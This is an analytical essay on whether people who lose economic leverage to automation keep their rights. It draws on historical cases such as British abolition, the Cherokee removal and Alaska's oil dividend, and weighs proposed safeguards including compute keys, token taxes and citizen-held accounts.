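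Disabled people have also won remedies for themselves. A 1973 law banned discrimination by organisations that received federal money, but the American government delayed the regulations needed to implement it. In April 1977 more than a hundred disabled people and their supporters occupied a federal office in San Francisco for over three weeks, and the government signed the regulations. Inaccessible buildings are a structural harm, since thousands of owners had each saved a little money by leaving out a ramp. The protesters had almost no work to withhold, so this is good evidence that people can get an expensive remedy without economic leverage. However, the law had already passed, a trade union helped them, and the government had to worry about how voters would react if police dragged people out of their wheelchairs.

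Most dependants today have relatives who speak up for them and whose work the economy needs. Automation would leave those relatives without economic power too. But support would become cheaper relative to output. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, so if output per person grew twentyfold, giving everyone today's average level of consumption would take about 3.5% of GDP. That is less than half the share that rich countries now spend on public pensions, so people at the top would not have to be unusually generous to pay for it.

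### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Relatives and fellow citizens have personal reasons to help, so a stronger test of moral norms is whether people will make sacrifices for outsiders. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) examine what they consider the most expensive example in modern history, Britain's effort to end other countries' slave trades in the sixty years after it abolished its own in 1807. They estimate that the effort cost about 1.8% of British national income a year and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. By comparison, the aid that rich countries gave without commercial conditions averaged 0.23% of national product between 1975 and 1996.

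Ships, courts and diplomacy made up only 0.05 percentage points of the 1.8%. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, so the estimate depends on how much British slave traders and planters would otherwise have earned. (The items in the published breakdown add up to 1.95%. They match the total only without lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with another item.)

Even so, Britons knew that abolition would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners, and officials expected this to require a 4% tax increase for ten years.

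The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery on the sugar islands was already in decline and that ending it suited British capitalism, a view Kaufmann and Pape call discredited. Sugar production reached a record in 1805, when British colonies supplied 55% of the world's sugar and their share was rising. By 1850 their share had fallen to 15%. Some suspected that Britain wanted to deprive its competitors of slaves, but by the late 1830s this would mainly have raised prices for British consumers, and the planters who stood to gain had lost their political influence. Self-interest explains Denmark's earlier ban on the slave trade better than it does Britain's. The trade mattered little to the Danish economy, Denmark's African forts were expensive, and its government expected larger powers to abolish the trade soon and then put pressure on smaller ones.

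Moral conviction therefore seems to have made a real difference in Britain, but disapproval alone had not been enough. Most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, yet there was no serious movement against it until the 1780s. A historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* describes people who learned about the slave trade, were horrified and did nothing.

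The people who finally acted were mostly Dissenters, Protestants outside the established Church. They saw slavery, the aristocracy and the Church hierarchy as parts of a corrupt order that endangered England's soul. The three largest denominations of Dissenters made up about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s. Because the main parties were closely matched, this small group could sometimes decide which of them governed. Dissenters and their allies gave the Whigs their winning margin in 1832 and could then insist on emancipation. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the balance of power in British politics mattered more than anything else.

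Enslaved Africans thus benefited from leverage that British voters held. The enslaved also had leverage of their own, because planters could not run sugar estates without them. Tens of thousands revolted in Jamaica in the winter of 1831 to 1832, which alarmed Parliament shortly before it voted for emancipation. Abolition shows that a society can accept large economic losses for a moral cause, but it isn't clear evidence that norms work without leverage.

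Accounts also differ on how much the naval campaign achieved. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the campaign used over 14% of the fleet at its peak, captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but was at best modestly successful until Brazil banned the trade in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80% of the trade because they count Brazil's ban as a result of British coercion.

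### The removal of the Cherokee

In the eighteenth century, the Cherokee of the American Southeast had goods and warriors that rival European empires wanted. As late as 1814, several hundred of them fought alongside Andrew Jackson, the future president, against a faction of the neighbouring Creeks. But Britain and Spain soon stopped competing for the region, so the United States no longer needed the Cherokee as allies. Planters, who used enslaved people to grow cotton, wanted Cherokee land, and prospectors then found gold there.

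The Cherokee responded much as the citizens of a constitutional state would, by adopting a written constitution in 1827, founding a newspaper and taking their case to court. Many white Americans supported them, and northern churches and women's groups sent petitions to Congress. The bill to move Indigenous nations west of the Mississippi passed the House of Representatives in 1830 by only 102 votes to 97.

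Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, Jackson did nothing to enforce it, and the state gave the land to white settlers by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee without authority from their government signed a treaty giving up all their eastern land for $5 million. Their principal chief, John Ross, sent the Senate a protest with more than 15,000 signatures, but the Senate approved the treaty with one vote more than the required two-thirds. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee who remained and forced them west. About 4,000 died, according to the usual estimate.

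The Cherokee had identified the harm, agreed on what they wanted, demanded it and won in court, but could not get anyone to carry out the judgment. Lost leverage only partly explains this. Racism also weakened the norms that might have protected them, and the land was very valuable to the people who wanted it. Being needed did not guarantee protection either. Georgia's planters at the time needed enslaved people's labour every day, but gave them no rights and used violence to stop them from withholding their work.

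### Did respect for individuals come from needing them?

Moral norms might not survive automation if they exist because people depend on each other's work. Woodhouse makes this argument in *You Will Eat The Bugs*, drawing on the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. A community of self-sufficient farmers can lose one household without much effect on the rest, but in a society of specialists everyone relies on everyone else. For example, Woodhouse notes that a few thousand airport security staff can disrupt air travel across the United States by staying at home. On his reading, Durkheim thought modern societies treat individual rights as almost sacred because those societies depend materially on each person. Woodhouse concludes that once people produce nothing of value, the state will have no reason to respect their rights.

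The example shows the power of a large group acting together, not of each individual in it. Specialisation can even make people easier to replace by dividing skilled work into simple tasks. India has held competitive elections for most of its independent history, though labour there has been cheap throughout, which contradicts Woodhouse's further claim that democracy is impossible where labour is cheap.

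It is harder to tell whether dependence caused respect for individuals or merely grew up beside it. Industrial countries became richer, better educated and less religious in the same period, and any of these changes might have affected their morals. Several comparisons could help:

- If dependence is the cause, rights should usually expand after an economy becomes more specialised, and not before.
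- Highly specialised economies should rarely treat individuals as disposable. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union are large exceptions.
- Respect should weaken where people stop being needed but stay rich and educated. Deindustrialised towns are a poor test, because national laws and voters elsewhere still protect their residents.

The simplest version of the theory does not easily explain why people with the most severe disabilities gained many rights after 1970 without becoming more useful to the economy. A defender could reply that people's dependence on one another produced a general respect for persons, which then spread to those nobody depended on. This is plausible, but it weakens Woodhouse's prediction, because respect that could spread to people who had never been needed might also last for people who are no longer needed.

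### How long a norm can outlast its cause

Most people learn their moral beliefs when they are young, so the officials who run a country usually learned theirs several decades earlier. Even if respect for individuals arose because governments depended on their work, it would not disappear as soon as that dependence ended.

Suppose 90% of officials believe that the state must look after everyone, and that the share holding this belief shrinks by a fifth each time it passes to a new generation. The share falls to 72% after one generation, 58% after two and 46% after three. If a generation lasts 25 years, most officials would still hold the belief for more than half a century. The share would fall faster if ambitious officials found that dropping the belief helped their careers.

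Institutions can slow the decline. Kaufmann and Pape think that by the 1840s inertia and national prestige may have helped keep Britain's campaign going, along with the moral commitment that had started it. In 1850 Parliament defeated a motion to withdraw the squadron patrolling the African coast. A welfare ministry could similarly keep paying people because its staff had always done so and would be embarrassed to stop.

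But protective norms can collapse within a few years. Hitler's government passed its sterilisation law less than six months after he took power and was killing disabled children and adults by the end of 1939. Many of the senior doctors who organised the killings had trained long before he took power, so growing up under Nazi rule cannot explain why they took part.

### Whether competition would punish generosity

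Norms may also disappear because the states that hold them lose ground to others. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other political organisations because they could rationalise their economies and were better able to wage war. MacInnes and co-authors (2024), whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, similarly argue that a technology that looks beneficial may make people worse off if it helps unequal states compete.

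Full automation would remove the advantage that generous states have had from educated workers and willing soldiers. Two automated countries could start with economies of the same size, with one supporting its whole population and growing by 9% a year while the other invests that money in more machines and grows by 10%. After 50 years, the second economy would be about 58% larger.

Whether that would matter depends on what the larger country could do with its advantage. If the smaller one could still deter an attack, its people might live well for centuries beside a richer neighbour. Britain gave up nearly 2% of its income a year for sixty years, quarrelled with France and the United States over searches of their ships, and was still the leading naval power at the end. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also points out that competition without coercion has been a major source of human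 progress, since countries and firms can copy what works. But it warns that AI could make blackmail and extortion much easier, which might leave a slower country more exposed.

Competition could also determine how quickly states face this choice. *Technological Change and the International System* finds, in two hundred years of data, that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated among them, because leaders fear attack or coercion. A world of several closely matched AI powers might therefore automate sooner than one with a single dominant power, leaving less time for agreements that protect generous states. A dominant power could remain generous for longer, but its people would then depend even more on its own norms.

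### Who decides which complaints count

Moral norms seem most likely to protect people when helping them requires little sacrifice and the harm is easy to see. Providing food, shelter and medical care could meet both conditions in a rich automated economy, and the Gulf monarchies already provide generously for citizens who cannot remove them from power. Sympathy alone is less likely to persuade powerful people to accept limits on what they may do, because they can refuse those limits and still think of themselves as kind.

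When Parliament ended slavery in the British colonies, it accepted slave owners' complaint that they were losing property and paid them £20 million. It paid the enslaved people nothing for their unpaid labour and made most of them keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Many abolitionists objected, and their campaign helped end apprenticeship early, but the formerly enslaved had no seats in the Parliament that set the terms.

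The same problem remains in much milder forms. In many American states, a court can appoint a guardian to decide where a disabled adult lives, and in some states the adult may also lose the right to vote. A conscientious guardian may find him a comfortable home with good staff. But if he would rather live somewhere worse with a friend, he has to persuade the guardian or a judge that his preference is reasonable.

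The families that an automated housing system moves from town to town could face a ministry like this. Its officials might repair a leaking roof within an hour and feel ashamed if a child went hungry. But if residents asked for the right to refuse a move, the same officials might sincerely tell them that the next house was better.

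## New sources of leverage and the time left to create them

The families in the automated housing system would not have to rely on officials' sympathy if they controlled something the ministry needed. After their work had lost its value, people might still own or control assets such as company shares, computing power and the land that data centres stand on. Most of these would bring in an income, but fewer would give people anything to withhold, and people could lose all of them if those who enforce the law stopped respecting their rights to them.

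### Shares in automated companies

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that humans as a group could stay rich after their work became worthless. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, they may multiply until competition pushes those wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI earnings.

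Davidson accepts that this would concentrate wealth. Suppose 100 people earn wages of 0.6 each, and ten of them also own all the capital, which pays each owner 4. Total income is 100. Automation then triples it to 300 and ends wages. The ten owners receive 30 each and the other 90 people receive nothing, although all the income still goes to humans.

Buying shares early might help, but someone replying on Jan Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A stock market listing removes that barrier only for people with savings, and even they could fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues mention the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but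 still lost power to entrepreneurs. If the value of a family's shares grew by 5% a year in an economy growing by 10%, the family would be more than four times as rich after 30 years, but its share of the country's wealth would have fallen by three-quarters.

Shareholders also have little to withhold. When someone sells a share in protest, the buyer takes her place and the company loses nothing. Investors can refuse to provide new money, but that matters only if the company can't pay for its own growth. Shareholders can still vote, so if every citizen held an equal stake in the country's AI companies, a majority could replace the directors. This explicit control would work only as long as courts enforced company law.

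Kulveit made a similar point about property in general. He wrote that Americans and Britons tend to think of property rights as very stable, but that these rights depend on the state, and that this dependence would matter even more if everyone lived off property. Davidson asked why it would matter more, since property already depends completely on the state. The reply was that theft does less harm to people who can still earn a living than to someone like a pensioner, who may starve if he loses his pension.

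This explains why confiscation would hurt more. To explain why it would also become more likely, Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warn that competition from fast-multiplying AI could leave people too weak to preserve their property rights. Large owners might still defend property law for their own sake, and small owners would benefit if the same law covered everyone. But as Hadfield and Weingast noted, a legal order only has to serve the people essential to enforcing it, so a government could protect large fortunes and tax small ones away.

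### Keys to computing power

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that a government that hands out wealth may later stop doing so. They therefore propose also giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of computing capacity, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. They compare this control with workers' present power to withhold their work.

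Suppose a country has 50 million adults, and their keys control half of its AI chips. If 30 million of them refused to activate their keys, 30% of the country's chips would stop working. The government could not quickly replace that many chips, so it would have a reason to negotiate. A person who had never had a job could withhold as much as an engineer. The refusal would also stop production, which a shareholder's protest would not do.

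Leasing could undo much of this. Most people would presumably rent out their keys for the income, and someone who had signed a ten-year lease could not join a protest until it ended. The poorest people would have the strongest reason to accept a large payment for a long lease. A law could limit leases to a month, which would give everyone a monthly chance to refuse to renew. Free riding would remain a problem, since each protester would lose rent to win a remedy that benefited everybody.

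Keys are also easier to confiscate than skills. Whoever ran the key system could cancel or reassign a key, but nobody can transfer a harbour pilot's knowledge of a channel by editing a database. A company could also install new chips that worked without a key. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the proposal in only a few sentences and don't explain who would run the system. They suggest elsewhere that chips should report their location to prevent smuggling, which might also help to find chips outside the scheme. But governments would do the searching, and they might be the ones citizens needed to restrain.

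### Taxes on AI use

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models read and write. Under a 10% tax, an AI company that sold $1 worth of tokens would pay 10 cents to the government of the country where people used the AI. Countries without AI companies of their own could therefore collect the tax too.

A company could cheat by misreporting how many tokens it had sold. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies running the models check the count, first by testing the model from outside. If that failed, the cloud companies would apply a standard charge based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system's inner workings. The same duties would apply to companies that both develop models and run the data centres, so those companies would apparently check themselves.

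To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses buying AI to make something else. An insurance company that replaced its clerks with AI would therefore seem to pay no tax on the tokens that did the clerks' work. This fits poorly with the paper's argument for robot taxes, that the tax system should stop favouring machines over workers.

A token tax could pay for a basic income, as could the value-added tax on AI services that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. But like other consumption taxes, a token tax would give citizens almost nothing to withhold from the government, which would depend more on the cloud companies that counted the tokens.

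### Local consent to data centres

Data centres need land, electricity, water and permits, and the people who live nearby often have some say over these. Hendrycks and colleagues note that bottlenecks, such as the legal requirements for building a factory, could help determine who gains from automation. A county council that can refuse planning permission may control one of the few things an AI company cannot get from its own AI.

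Disputes over data centres were common in the United States by 2026, mostly about electricity bills, water and noise. In January Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills, and to stop asking local governments for property tax breaks. Legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed temporary bans on new data centres. Microsoft's promise looks like a concession to people whose consent it needed, even though it mostly did not need their work.

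When a town refuses a data centre, the developer can often build elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the project on land outside the city, and state regulators later approved its electricity contract. A town that refuses on its own may lose the tax revenue and still have the data centre nearby. Towns would have more leverage if they refused together, but each would then be tempted to accept a data centre for the revenue. A state or national government could also take the decision away from them.

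Local consent is better suited to local complaints than to structural harms. Residents worried about their electricity bills can ask for lower ones. They have much less reason to hold out for a law that reopens accountancy to beginners, most of whom live in distant cities. A national legislature could make such a law a condition of every permit, but it would be using its existing authority to legislate.

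### When the state pays everyone

Governments could also own the capital and pay people from it. This would replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then rely on the state for their income just as it lost its reasons to serve them. The state would also gain economic leverage over them.

The Alaska Permanent Fund is a better test of this objection than Norway's oil fund, because Norwegians still pay a lot of tax. Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to save at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues in the fund, and residents have received a yearly dividend from it since 1982. The state abolished its personal income tax in 1980. The fund now pays for 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, according to Chilkat Valley News, so residents have little tax to withhold from the state government.

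State law sets the dividend by a formula that takes 21% of the fund's net income over five years and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $13 billion over those five years and 650,000 people qualified, each would receive $2,100.

In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a severe budget shortfall, cut the dividend roughly in half. According to *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, the Alaska Supreme Court's 2017 ruling on the cut, the legislature had approved an estimated $1.362 billion under the formula. Walker used his veto to reduce this to $695.65 million, and each resident received $1,022. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but it met in July and did not do so. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the cut his most difficult decision as governor and said it was necessary to ensure future dividends.

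State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, so that the money needed no yearly approval and no governor could veto it. The court disagreed. Alaska's constitution prohibits setting aside revenue for a special purpose, and the court held that the amendment exempted only money going into the fund. It ruled that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" unless voters amended the constitution again.

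The case depended largely on the phrase "except as provided in section 15", whose meaning nobody had settled while dividends were being paid without dispute. McGee (2020), in *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right in its Decision*, doubts that voters in 1976 would have understood "provided" as narrowly as the court did. He also writes that the dividend needed no yearly approval before 2016, whereas the court found that legislators had approved it every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this dispute.

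The cuts continued after the ruling:

| Year | Amount under the formula | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | More than $2,300 | $1,100 |
| 2019 | About $3,000 | $1,600 |
| 2025 | About $3,900 | $1,000 |

The figures for 2017 come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, wanted to pay the full amount but said in 2019 that only the legislature could add money to the budget, according to Alaska Public Media's *Governor signs $1,600 PFD* (2019). The full dividend for 2025 would have left the state with a $2.1 billion deficit, according to Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Senate committee drops proposed 2025 PFD to $1,000 per recipient* (2025). Residents received $1,000, which KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) calls the smallest dividend in the state's history after adjusting for inflation.

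For 2026 Dunleavy proposed roughly $3,600, which would have used about half of the state's savings. Residents got $1,200, made up of a $1,000 dividend and $200 of energy relief (El Cronista, *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October*, 2026). The formula is still law, but legislators do not have to follow it.

Alaska supports part of the shifted-burden objection. The state did not rely on taxing its residents' incomes, and it reduced their dividends with a single veto and had not restored them a decade later. But elected officials made these decisions, and they had other spending to fund. At $3,900 each, the 2025 dividend would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than the budgets of the state's education and health departments combined. Many Alaskans may have preferred to fund the schools. Since 2020, lawmakers have also approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, which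 suggests that voters still have some influence.

There is also little sign that Alaska's government has used the dividend to control people, which is the more worrying half of the objection. Most Alaskans live on wages, so a cut of $1,000 or $2,000 would disappoint them but not ruin them. A government that paid people's whole income could frighten them far more by threatening to halve it.

To avoid yearly decisions about payments, Davidson suggests that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. If Alaska had divided its $83 billion fund equally among the roughly 685,000 people who received the 2025 dividend, each would own about $121,000. A governor could not cut that amount by changing one figure in a budget, because the state would have to tax or seize money in each person's account.

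Alaska would then have to find another way to pay for more than half of its state operations, probably by taxing residents. This would make the government depend on them again, though perhaps only to a limited extent, because residents could not withhold the tax if the state deducted it from their accounts before they received their returns.

### The case for waiting

Davidson would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later. He thinks AI takeover and coups need attention now because it may be too late to stop them once they become obvious. A gradual loss of influence would give people time to study the problem as it happened, so they would understand it far better than anyone does today, and they could ask powerful AI for help. If the loss became severe enough to threaten everyone, everyone would have a very strong reason to solve the problem.

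The industrial revolution gives this view some support. Irwin and colleagues describe "Engel's Pause", a period from about 1790 to 1830 when real wages in Britain stagnated although output per worker rose quickly. Workers eventually found jobs in the factories that had replaced their old trades, and living standards improved without anyone needing to foresee the problem in 1790.

But those workers waited 40 years, and factories needed them when they won a larger share. Irwin and colleagues cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology makes most people better off only if it makes workers more productive and they have enough bargaining power to claim some of the gains. The recovery from Engel's Pause is therefore weak evidence about a harm caused by people losing their bargaining power.

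Better knowledge would mostly help people notice a harm and agree on a remedy, and would do less to help them compel anyone to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues say the process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction", and Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass token taxes while they still have an incentive to. AI advice might not be enough either. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today when better ones are available.

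Leverage might also disappear earlier than job losses suggest. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon make useless. If students avoided accountancy because they expected AI to take it over, fewer accountants could strike when it did, and employers would have a stronger reason to finish automating the work.

### One harm recognised in three different years

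An invented timeline shows how much the delay could matter. In the country with the automated housing system, the government starts moving families in 2030. Granting a right of appeal would cost it 4. Ignoring residents would cost it 10 in 2030 through strikes and unpaid taxes, but this falls by 1 a year as machines take over, until it reaches zero in 2040. Votes and courts impose a further penalty of 1 throughout. After residents recognise the harm, they need three years to agree on a remedy and organise behind it. (Repression would make things worse for them, and the example leaves it out.)

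| Residents recognise the harm | Cost of ignoring them at that point | They press their demand | Cost of ignoring them by then | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 10 | 2034 | 7 | Grants a right of appeal |
| 2035 | 6 | 2038 | 3 | Refuses |
| 2041 | 1 | 2044 | 1 | Refuses |

The residents who recognise the harm in 2035 could have won that year, but they lose their leverage while organising. Davidson's argument is most persuasive in this case. If AI helped them agree on a remedy within six months, the government would still lose about 5.5 by ignoring them, and it would give way. The same help would not save the residents of 2041, because the government would refuse them even if they took three days instead of three years.

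Waiting would be safe if formal rules were strong enough by themselves. If votes and courts imposed a penalty of 5, residents would win in all three cases. So the disagreement about timing comes partly from the older disagreement about whether votes and courts work without leverage. Someone who is confident that they do can wait for better information, but anyone who is unsure has a reason to strengthen them while leverage remains, because residents who secured a penalty of 5 in 2034 could use it against harms that nobody had yet thought of.

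Real residents would not know where they were on such a timeline, and employment figures might give them little warning. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points beyond which people would lose critical influence as a question for future research.

### What would be hard to undo

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, and changing that takes two-thirds of both houses of the legislature and a majority of voters. The principal survived ten years of budget disputes. Only an ordinary law protects the dividend formula, which stopped determining what people received as soon as one governor found it too expensive.

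By that standard, a token tax would be among the weaker safeguards, because a legislature could repeal it or cut the rate in any budget. Accounts in people's own names would be stronger, because a government would have to take from each owner openly. Keys to computing power might be stronger still if manufacturers built the locks into every chip, but very weak if one ministry kept the list of who held which key. A constitutional right to appeal an automated decision would also be hard to repeal, but it would help only if somebody enforced it.

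Some choices are safer to postpone because they would be hard to undo. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose giving AI systems property or voting rights for the foreseeable future. Because an AI agent can be copied in seconds while a person takes decades to raise, AIs with these rights could soon outnumber the human owners and voters. A legislature that had granted the rights by mistake might then need the new voters' consent to withdraw them.

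### The price of acting too early

A safeguard that is hard to remove is also hard to correct. The delegates who wrote Alaska's constitution in the 1950s considered it "a fiscal evil" to set revenue aside for particular purposes, because they wanted legislators to compare the state's needs every year. If voters had put the dividend formula into the constitution in 1982, dividend supporters would have had the protection they wanted in court, but the state would have had to pay $3,900 per person in 2025 by cutting services such as schools and Medicaid, raising taxes or spending its savings.

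Lawmakers could also protect the wrong thing. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a key to a particular set of chips issued in 2026 might be almost worthless by 2036, whereas a key to a fixed share of all the chips in use would keep its value. A tax on tokens would raise little if developers found another way to charge for AI, or if people ran models on their own computers, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

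Taxes and limits on AI would also delay some of its benefits, such as cheaper medical advice, and people who went without them would lose out even if mass automation never came. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more value is lost to a restriction, the harder companies will try to get around it. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. So far AI has not displaced workers across the economy, and voters may reasonably hesitate to give up much to guard against that.

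A legislature could reduce these losses by passing a safeguard now that takes effect later. For example, a law could issue every adult a key to computing power once wages fall below 40% of national income. The law would cost almost nothing until then, and legislators would vote on it while they still needed workers and taxpayers.

The trigger would be hard to choose, because workers can lose leverage while wages hold steady. A future government could also change how it measured national income, or repeal the law when the figure approached 40%. Putting the trigger in a constitution and letting courts decide when it had been met would make both harder, though the courts would need somebody to enforce their decision.
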